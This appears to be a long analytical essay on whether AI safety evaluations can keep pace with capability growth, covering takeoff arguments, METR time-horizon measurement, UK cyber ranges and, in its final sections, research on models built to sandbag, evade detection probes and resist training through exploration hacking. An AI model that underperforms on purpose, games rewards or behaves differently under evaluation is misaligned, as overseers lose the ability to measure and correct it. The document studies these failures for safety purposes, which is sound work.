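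Evaluators may also be slow to learn that the doubling time has changed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that by the time a benchmark trend reveals faster progress, the research behind the models is already over. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. To allow for the delay, its policy counts a doubling in the rate of progress that the company expects as well as one it has observed. This makes an earlier warning possible, but that warning depends on a forecast.

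### The case for a fast takeoff

The calculations so far use a fixed doubling time. People who expect a fast takeoff think it will shrink, because AI can learn to do AI research.

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could then design one better still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument shows how the process could start but not how fast it would go, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

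Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up that question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013, asking what returns a mind gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies out. If it leads to more than one, the process grows like a nuclear chain reaction. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are only a few times the size of chimpanzees', yet humans can do vastly more, so he saw little sign that intelligence meets steeply diminishing returns around the human level. The comparison is suggestive, but natural selection works very differently from a laboratory, which has to buy chips and wait for experiments to finish.

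In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the argument testable against data. They held the supply of chips fixed and asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, a number they call r. If AI does all the research, better software increases research effort, which improves the software further. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. From estimates of past progress, Eth and Davidson concluded that this feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

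In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months and r is 2, the next four take about 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months, so software becomes 32 times as efficient in under 17 months, compared with 30 months at a steady pace. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes a year and the third takes two. A fairly small error in estimating r can therefore change the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

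If r is 2 and the margin is fourfold, evaluators who need three months for their tests would finish comfortably in time at the start, when the next two doublings take more than ten months. About 15 months later, the next two doublings would take only about 2.6 months, so the same tests would finish late. The evaluators would have little warning, because all their earlier tests would have finished in time.

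Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list reasons to expect at least some speed-up. A company can run many copies of an automated researcher at once, around the clock. But the need for computing power to run experiments and the friction of fitting AI into an organisation's work could both slow progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though the blogger allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. The doubling in pace would also be consistent with the early part of a much gentler curve.

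### The case for gradual change

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is fairly good at it. That weaker system would already speed up research and change the economy, so the stronger one would arrive in a world that was already changing quickly and had some experience of AI. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than 20 years, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

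Christiano's argument applies more to the margin in the formula than to the doubling time. If weaker versions of a dangerous ability come first, the precursors that Barnett and Thiergart worry about will usually exist, and evaluators can practise on systems whose mistakes are survivable. They would still need to be quick, because a gradual takeoff with a doubling time of 1.8 months leaves less time than an abrupt improvement that everyone saw coming a year ahead.

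In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason for expecting gradual change. They distinguish progress in AI methods from adoption by people and organisations, which they expect to take decades in many fields. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. On this view, hospitals and power companies won't hand critical decisions to a new model as soon as it comes out, so evaluators can learn from limited use before the stakes become high.

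Slow adoption helps most with harms that depend on wide use. It helps much less with cyberattacks, because a criminal can use a new model without waiting for businesses to reorganise. It may help least inside AI companies, where developers can use a model before releasing it and have strong reasons to do so. Chan and colleagues cite a company figure from 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. If a model's most consequential early use is helping to build its successor, slow adoption by hospitals gives evaluators no extra time to test it.

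The same applies to delays in release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public so that safety measures can keep up. The pause gives evaluators time before outsiders can misuse a model. Giving them time before the model affects AI research would also require limiting its internal use or testing it before that use begins.

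### Whether the claim needs a fast takeoff

If D, L and m all stay constant, growth in capabilities doesn't change whether tests are in time. If the lag is already too long, tests will be late for every generation, but steady growth doesn't make the problem worse by itself.

The lag will probably grow. Suppose evaluators want to compare a model with a skilled person on the longest tasks the model can do, and those tasks now take the person one working day. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the tasks will take about ten working days a year from now and about 100 a year after that. One person would then have to work for nearly five months to provide a single human result. Hiring more people would provide more results, but no sooner. Evaluators could break the work into shorter pieces or use tasks with outcomes that a computer can check, but they would then be assuming that a model that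 handles the pieces can handle the whole, or the reverse.

AI may also shorten the lag. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal method that would find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. The company met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, almost three months ahead of schedule. This is a favourable case for using AI to speed up safety work, because a successful attack on a filter is fairly easy to recognise. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research in general will be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure.

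Suppose a three-month lag consists of two months of building and running tests and one month in which people review the results and decide. If AI makes the testing four times as fast, the total lag falls to a month and a half, which exactly offsets a halving of the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8. Even if testing were instantaneous, the month of review would remain, and with a fourfold margin that would be too long once ability doubled more than twice a month. Companies could let AI do the reviewing too, but Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence, and checking for that takes time.

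## The record: tests reaching their limits, and tests compared with real work

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from METR's time-horizon tests, which are probably the most quoted measurements in AI. METR introduced them in March 2025 and has since had to add longer tasks twice, because the best models were passing most of the old ones. Their history shows what can happen to a measurement when models become too capable for it.

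### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a way to put very different tasks on one scale. Fixing a bug and training a small image classifier have little in common, but both can be measured by how long they take a person.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results.

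Next the testers give the model tools and try it on a small practice set, where they choose its scaffolding and fix trivial faults. On the main set they let it attempt each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs. They compare how often it succeeds with how long the tasks take a person, using a logarithmic scale for time, so that going from one hour to two covers the same distance as going from eight to 16. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the testers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to them:

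P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, P(t) is the chance that the model succeeds, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The time horizon is h, because P(t) is one half when t equals h. Setting P(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/b). A model with h = 2 hours and b = 1 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. An exponential curve fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and its slope gives the doubling time.

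A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times with what a new hire or freelancer would need, and someone who already knew the project would usually be quicker.

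### Why the estimate gets worse as models improve

To locate the midpoint of the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, curves with very different midpoints fit the results almost equally well. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

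The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the interval covers more than a year of progress. METR's test could show that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors but couldn't distinguish it from a model that might be expected a year later.

METR had already tried to fix this at the start of 2026, when it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit then fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, so the human times were least certain for the tasks that mattered most to the best models' scores.

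Changing the tasks also changed the measured trend and the estimates for the same models. Horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days with the old set and every 131 days with the new one. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them.

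In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

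That makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which doesn't change the trend. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with task length. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons could be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

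METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a warning on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the alarm that followed. He argued that the tasks had run out only at the 50% success level, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%.

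He is right that the 80% horizon is easier to measure, since it falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has many. It is also the better figure for an employer who needs reliable work. It is less useful to someone worried about misuse, because a criminal can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

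Even when the tasks are ready, one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious runs. METR also has limited staff, and at one point it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member predicted that time horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that colleagues could build tasks to measure horizons that long.

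### METR's update of November 2026

METR did build longer tasks. In the update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from this update and applies to METR's tasks, which are largely software. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

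The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR included some new tasks that have no answer a computer can check, because much of AI research involves such tasks. For example, a researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running and whether a surprising result is real. If models improve only on tasks with checkable answers, a chart based on those tasks will exaggerate how close the models are to doing research.

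Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's report on the update, describes two of these tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. METR did rate some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, though, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

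One likely reason for the difference is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A computer can check each attempt at code or mathematics, but nobody can define success so precisely for tasks that need judgement.

If AI could design good tests, testers might be able to keep up, because the months it takes to build tests could shrink as fast as time horizons grow. In November 2026, AI could help people build and run tests but couldn't reliably come up with ones worth running. Most of the abilities evaluators want to test, such as hacking, are checkable, but the work of testing them is mostly a matter of judgement. Training methods that favour checkable tasks will therefore tend to improve the models faster than the testing. AI's improvement at designing tests within a year is real evidence the other way, and another year like it could put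 AI-designed tests clearly above METR's bar.

Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that AI will change society abruptly, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### The UK's simulated networks

Models have reached the limits of hacking tests even faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had compromised that hardest network without human help in every run that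 finished. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

Some conditions made the test demanding. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to do original security research. Other conditions made it easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. That is right for a test of capability, but it means the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

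So the result may overstate the danger to a company with an alert security team, and it doesn't show the upper limit of the models' abilities. A model's failure on this range used to be informative, because the network was hard and other models were failing too. Since December the institute has needed a harder range to find out what these models can't do. The test reached its limit even in a field where scoring is easy, since anyone can see whether a network has been taken over.

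### What harder tests cost

Longer tasks take longer to build, and a person has to complete each one to measure how long it takes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that METR would need more than 3,200 hours of specialist work, costing over $1 million, to get two human completion times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. According to the same essay, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost about $100,000.

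Timing tasks costs more as models improve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, and 50 tasks at the limit of what a model could then do would take 32,000 hours to time and cost more than ten million dollars.

Leading companies could afford this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers at the 90th percentile of usage each use $23,000 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, or a million dollars' worth in about six weeks. The sum matters more for a nonprofit such as METR.

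METR estimates how long most of its long tasks take people instead of timing them, which is less precise. It is also piloting a different design. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to make a training program run faster, each with help from one of two randomly assigned AI models. This design measures how much more one model helps people than another, and it takes eight hours per person however capable the models become. But it can't set an upper bound on what a model could do alone, and people may be slow to discover what a new model is good for.

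### When tests make models look too capable

For most of the time people have been quoting METR's chart, outsiders had little idea how its hours compared with hours of real work. In September 2026 OpenAI published estimates of the share of research tasks inside the company that agents complete on their own, and in November it published a longer series of these estimates.

| Human work the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
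|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but from a much lower level than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

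Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages gives approximate time horizons. With each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, and the October figure is about a twelfth of 27 hours. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On this reading, agents became much better at long tasks but still failed a fair share of short ones. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures are less certain still because they lie well outside the range of the data.

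In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same kind of data to argue against the benchmarks. He finds that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He adds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the popular forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

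The gap is real, but part of it comes from comparing different things. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI ability, assuming that a gain of about five points doubles the time horizon, as it did for models METR had tested. The human times also come from different kinds of people. METR timed newcomers, while OpenAI's tasks belong to researchers who know their own systems. Naam says an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A tenfold difference would explain most of the gap, leaving a factor of three or four.

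The remainder probably reflects how tidy the test tasks are. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues acknowledged: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes are seldom punished. Witkin also thinks METR took its human times from a group that was too small and unrepresentative. METR's own work supports the complaint about tidiness. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

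SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked version of the SWE-bench programming problems, counts a change to a program as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. In March 2026 METR reported that the software projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes by recent AI agents. The agents might still be capable of better work, since a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and try again. METR warns only that it can be misleading to assume agents are as useful as their scores suggest without more elicitation or human feedback.

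Models can also raise their scores by reward hacking, which means getting the marks without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in the test files. METR looks for this with keyword searches and language models, and several people then check the suspicious runs. Any cheating they miss makes the model look more capable than it is. If they catch cheating, the run scores zero, but *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the zero can understate its ability.

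### Do the errors cancel out?

If tests overstate some abilities and understate others, the errors don't cancel out, because they affect different decisions. A company deciding whether to give an agent someone's job needs to know how well it does ordinary, untidy work, and benchmarks have overstated that. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know the most that a determined user could get out of it, which saturated tests can't measure.

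The overestimates weaken premise 1, that AI abilities grow quickly, where it concerns AI research. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. If research is as messy as OpenAI's figures suggest, evaluators may have that much more time before models can do most of it, which would make it easier to finish an assessment within the safety margin. Automating research also requires even the weakest steps to work, so an agent that monitors training runs well but writes poor serving code still needs people. However, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, though the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

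The extra time is much harder to count on for hacking. An agent that fails half the time is a poor substitute for an employee, who has to deal with whatever comes up, but an attacker can choose targets that suit the model and ignore the rest. The attacker also gets as clear a signal as the test provides, since a break-in either works or it doesn't. The main thing missing from the UK institute's hardest network was a team of defenders, which many small organisations also lack.

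Both kinds of error strengthen premise 2, that tests take time to build and show only what a model displays. Until September 2026, no one outside an AI company could see, month by month, how success on real research tasks compared with the benchmarks. By then, people had been drawing conclusions from the chart for a year and a half. Their forecasts may have been too alarming, but a test that needs a correction of uncertain size, possibly thirtyfold, leaves a wide evaluation gap whichever direction the error runs. Much of that gap could close without new theory if more companies published the same kind of information as OpenAI.

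### A scale without equal units

All of these comparisons treat ability as something that can double. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI justifies this. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on a benchmark doesn't represent a fixed amount, so a small step in score could be a huge step in capability or almost nothing. Lewis gives the example of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative and raising it further would matter much less. Scores can usually rank models, but they can't measure how much better one is than another.

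Time horizons are measured in hours, which are equal units of human time, but nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as hard for a model as going from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks. A model that learned to keep good notes and correct its own mistakes might complete very long tasks almost as easily as long ones, so a modest improvement could raise its horizon sharply. Indexes that combine many benchmarks have the same problem. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's index of its own models rose by 16.4 points a year and a similar index from the research group Epoch AI rose by 14, but the two use different mixtures of tests, so the figures don't show whose models improved faster.

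Lewis's objection is weaker against the finding that models improved fast. They went from failing on the hardest British network to beating it every time, and no choice of units changes that. A company can also write a safety rule without a scale, by naming a task and stating what it will do when a model succeeds. But such a rule includes no safety margin, and a ranking can't show whether a model that fails today is one month or three years of progress away from success.

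## Experiments with models that hide abilities

Testing whether a method can detect sandbagging is hard with ordinary models, because if the method finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the method doesn't work. Researchers therefore build models that hide an ability they know is there, and measure how much of it evaluators can recover.

In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues published *AI Sandbagging*, which defined the problem for tests of modern AI. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), they showed that frontier models could selectively underperform when instructed to. That is very different from a model deciding to underperform on its own.

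### Recovering an ability with a few correct answers

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning could bring back a hidden ability. The password-locked models did a task well only if the prompt contained a secret password, and otherwise performed like a much weaker model. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover it without the password, on tasks that included writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

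Fine-tuning for this purpose starts with a few problems and their correct worked answers, called demonstrations. The evaluator trains the model repeatedly on these, then tests it on different problems so that memorised answers can't raise the score.

For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because the letter of the right option contains much less information than a page of code.

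One worked answer can't teach a model to program, so the most likely explanation is that a locked model already has both a good and a bad way of answering, and a correct demonstration makes it switch to the good one. That would also explain why training on one type of mathematics problem improved the model's answers to other types. In some cases, training even unlocked abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden behind a different password.

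The results were worse when the demonstrations were often wrong. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model. The locked models then outperformed Llama 7B but often did much worse than they could with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which looked for dangerous abilities by training the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

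The same thing could happen where no human knows the correct answer, because the model might settle at about the level of the best human attempts.

If evaluators can recognise a correct answer but can't write one, they can let the model try and reward its successes. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues collected 640 attempts per round, trained the model on the best 64, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked less well for mathematics, where the locked model's default answers were so poor that there was little to reward. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would probably fail all 32,000 attempts in this procedure.

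Another method requires no demonstrations. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random changes to models' weights. This normally makes a model perform worse, but it could considerably improve the performance of models that researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, presumably because the noise disrupted the holding back before it damaged the ability itself. The effect can be expressed as an improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise, so a model that goes from 30% to 60% has a ratio of 2.

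### The UK auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know this, and may miss hidden abilities or wrongly conclude that a model is hiding some. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested both risks in a contest organised mainly by the UK AI Security Institute.

A red team of three or four people built five models and chose the tests. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models sandbagged, Cedar on nearly every test and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be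 benign.

To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each benign model was, with evidence a referee could follow. It did much worse in the final game than in a trial game with simpler models, where it had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, without training | With training |
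|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. It said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence, but that doesn't explain why it cleared Cedar and accused all three benign models.

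The blue team had relied mostly on what the models wrote. Nobody found anything suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which looked like those of a real, weaker model. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier work, including van der Weij's, had shown that models could lower their performance to about the level of a less capable system. Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The evaluators expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, so they mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. An AI tool reading Baobab's answers flagged its score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half.

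Changing the prompt didn't help much either. The blue team tried the usual methods and 16 additional system prompts, some of them Bible verses. Many prompts, including apparently irrelevant ones, raised benign models' scores at least as much as sandbaggers' scores.

Later researchers have looked for statistical signs of sandbagging instead. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a test that neuropsychologists use to catch patients who fake memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform favoured certain positions in the list of options, whatever those options contained, rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*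 (2026) proposes using that pattern as a warning sign. One small Llama model gave 58% of its answers in just two positions. A more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers as well as a normal score.

White-box methods did better in the UK game, though the blue team didn't benefit from them. The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also fired on double negatives in Baobab and Oak. The team couldn't separate these false alarms from a real signal, so it didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct reading for Cedar. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites more recent evidence that probes vary from model to model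 and generalise poorly across types of deception.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to the models' weights. They had seen improvement ratios of about 2 in models that had only been told to sandbag. In Cedar and Oak, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, and the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. An evaluator who found a ratio of 1.06 would have learned almost nothing about whether the model was sandbagging. These results are much less encouraging for noise injection than those of the 2024 work.

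### What training achieved in the game

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, the team trained a model on one correct answer from a much stronger model and looked for a jump in the score. Cedar improved so much across the tests that the team went from 25% to 96% confident that it was sandbagging.

Oak escaped detection because the evaluators ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise. They had trained it on other tasks, hoping this would also raise its hacking score, but the score did not change. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, its score rose by about 35 points. Cedar, however, had improved at hacking by 17 percentage points after training on a single science question. So training on one task can reveal hidden ability on another if a model holds back broadly, but it may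 miss a model that holds back only on one dangerous task.

The evaluators' shortage of time was realistic. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the same institute had three working days to test an early version of that model. The game therefore supports premise 2, that tests take time to build and run. It also supports premise 3, because the evaluators missed Oak even though they already had a method that would have exposed it.

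Fine-tuning also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. One demonstration raised most models' scores at noughts and crosses to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the demonstrated moves. Even Oak's 35-point gain at hacking overstated its sandbagging, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. The rest of the gain was presumably new skill or ordinary under-elicitation.

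How much these false positives matter depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a company wants to know how dangerous a model could become, and training raises the model's score, the higher score is the relevant one, whether the model was hiding an ability or only needed a better example. But a company that wants to know whether its model is deceiving it can't tell from the improvement.

For this reason, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train models on the tested task to remove possible sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. They also call for research into whether such training will keep working. Their game had one blue team and ten models in all, too few to estimate error rates. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model.

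### Whether a model can resist the training

Greenblatt and colleagues found that training with rewards often recovered a hidden ability, but their models did nothing to prevent it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built 14-billion-parameter models that did. When a task appeared to be part of a safety test, these models used exploration hacking, which means they avoided succeeding so that the training had no successes to reward.

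One of these models normally passed about 65% of the tests on its code but only about 20% when it saw a sign of a safety evaluation. When the researchers then rewarded it for correct code, it kept performing well on ordinary tasks, but its score on the apparent safety tests stayed flat. Another model got worse at biology questions during training that rewarded correct answers, even as it learned to use its search tool more often. An evaluator who watched only the scores might have concluded that both models had reached their limits.

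Demonstrations worked on the same models. The biology model recovered fully after ten training steps, and the coding model after about 100. The coding demonstrations came from a smaller model, and Jang and colleagues had kept only the good ones. This is more encouraging than the Llama 7B result, because it suggests that a weak model can supply useful demonstrations if someone can filter out the mistakes. Filtering doesn't help when nobody can recognise a correct answer, or when the weaker model never produces one.

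Jang and colleagues also found that it was harder for models to resist training when the reward was fine-grained. If a program has to pass 20 separate tests, even a deliberately poor attempt may pass a few more than the last one, and training can reinforce that improvement. Multiple-choice questions don't offer this partial credit because each answer is either right or wrong. Evaluators can apply this finding now by breaking tasks into parts and scoring each part separately.

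A second AI could also identify the sandbaggers from their final answers alone when they were compared with smaller benign models. Adding noise to the weights briefly improved their scores on the apparent safety tests, then ruined those scores. But these models openly planned to underperform in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Cedar gave no such clues, so it was harder to detect from transcripts. Jang and colleagues also tried only one reinforcement learning algorithm and one family of models, so stronger training might have overcome the resistance.

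### How far built models resemble frontier models

The successes with fine-tuning might not carry over to frontier models, because researchers trained the models in these experiments to hide their abilities, and the concealment may have been shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models on an artificial task. Some models learned the task first and learned to conceal it afterwards, while others learned to conceal from the start. Fine-tuning also unlocked the models that had concealed from the start, but it took two to four times as much data. An AI company could easily provide four to eight demonstrations instead of one or two, but nobody knows whether the ratio would be similar in a model thousands of times larger.

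Password-locked models also follow a simple rule about when to do badly. A frontier model that sandbagged for its own reasons would have to decide which tests matter, how badly to do and how to make the failure plausible. It should be easier to catch than Cedar if it makes these decisions in its written reasoning, but it may be harder to catch if it can make them without writing anything down, because it could adapt to whatever the evaluators try. Taylor and colleagues mention that such a model might perform well whenever it suspects it is in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

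Demonstrations may also become harder to write. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* raises the possibility that future models will reason in idiosyncratic English, or without words at all. An evaluator could still supply a correct final answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a reasoning model on another model's answers could disrupt how the trained model reasons, and so weaken the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

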